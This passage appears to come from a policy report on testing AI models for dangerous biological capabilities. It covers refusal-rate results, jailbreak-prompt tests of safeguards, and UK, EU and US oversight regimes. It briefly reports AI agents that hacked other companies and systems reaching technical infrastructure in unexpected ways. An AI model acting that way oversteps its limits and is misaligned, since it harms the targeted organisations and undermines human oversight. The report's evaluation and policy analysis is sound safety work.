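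These decisions changed what developers need to demonstrate. For years, they could argue that a model was safe to release because it couldn't do anything very dangerous. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, predicted in comments to the publication Transformer that such arguments would fail within about a year. That is roughly what happened for novice-level help in biology. Developers now depend more on showing that their safeguards work, so testers have to measure those too. On SecureBio's BioTIER requests, Astra refused 82.9% of those it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

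Safeguard tests can also be misleading. OpenAI tested its models with a fixed set of prompts designed to bypass their refusals of high-risk biological requests. Astra resisted 97.3% of the prompts, while Sol resisted only 5.8%. The attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly, and the comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage. Capability tests remain necessary because they indicate how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed.

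As Apollo complained, testers still can't tell when they have fully elicited a model's capabilities, and OpenAI describes Astra's results only as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Laws, state institutes and outside auditors

Government testing has expanded in Britain but remains voluntary. By December 2025, the UK institute had tested more than 30 leading models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute their recent core models before release. Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law requiring testing, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports. The case of Mythos 5.1 two months later showed that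 the voluntary system guarantees little.

The European Union has gone further. Its Code of Practice covers weapons-related ability, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. It can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the legal site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, hundreds of times the estimated cost of the Virology Capabilities Test.

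These powers address several of the testers' complaints. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a Commission decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the time limit. It may also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so a company could not comply by offering a slow, heavily capped one. The Commission can also arrange independent evaluations that include access to source code, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It has help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser whose work includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

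It is unclear how much this will improve biological testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first formal investigations, of OpenAI and Anthropic, could open in December 2026, but they concern agents that hacked other companies. Lawyers already dispute the Act's scope, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Even with the right to inspect a model, regulators still need a good test to run on it.

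The United States once required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but has since moved to voluntary promises. President Biden imposed the requirement in a 2023 order, which President Trump revoked on returning to office (CGTN, 2026). In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026).

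None of the dated commitments mentions biology or chemistry. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Auditors could still examine biological tests, but the stated aim reflects the year's hacking incidents. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells these assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is fair when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

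Outside pressure can improve incentives and access, and perhaps bring in more money, but it does much less to replace outdated tests. A new auditor will have to use existing tests or trust the developer's own.

### More tests or better ones

GPT-5.5 outscored the specialists on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, except for one person who had answered only two questions on one of the tests. A fifth test of the same kind would probably have given the same result, which is the main argument for improving tests before adding more.

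Passing a quiz is weak evidence that a model can help a novice if models that can't help usually pass it too. If a model that can help passes a quiz 90% of the time and one that can't passes it 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the model can help by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Passing five such quizzes multiplies the odds by 1.125⁵, or about 1.8. A better test, which the first model passes 80% of the time and the second 20%, multiplies the odds by 4 with a single pass. Matching that would take 12 of the weak quizzes, and their results would have to be independent, which is not the case for quizzes on closely related laboratory skills.

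Open Philanthropy described a better test for dangerous capabilities. Scores, whether high or low, should match how well the model performs in the real world. The tasks should include the hardest steps on a path to catastrophe and probably take leading experts days or more. The model should have to work out the necessary steps and connect them without supervision. A strong result on such a test could help show that a danger is real, which a quiz cannot do.

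In biology, this standard conflicts with safety, because a complete test of the hardest steps would also be a guide for an attacker. Better biological tests will therefore have to rely on harmless substitutes checked against laboratory trials. That work is slow and expensive, and more quizzes can't replace it.

The argument applies less well where testing has barely begun. Apollo wanted more tests as well as better ones because the existing tests didn't cover many routes to harm. WMDP, for example, omits radiological weapons. Its expert baseline in chemistry comes from two people, so even an ordinary chemistry test with 30 specialists for comparison would probably add more than another virology quiz.
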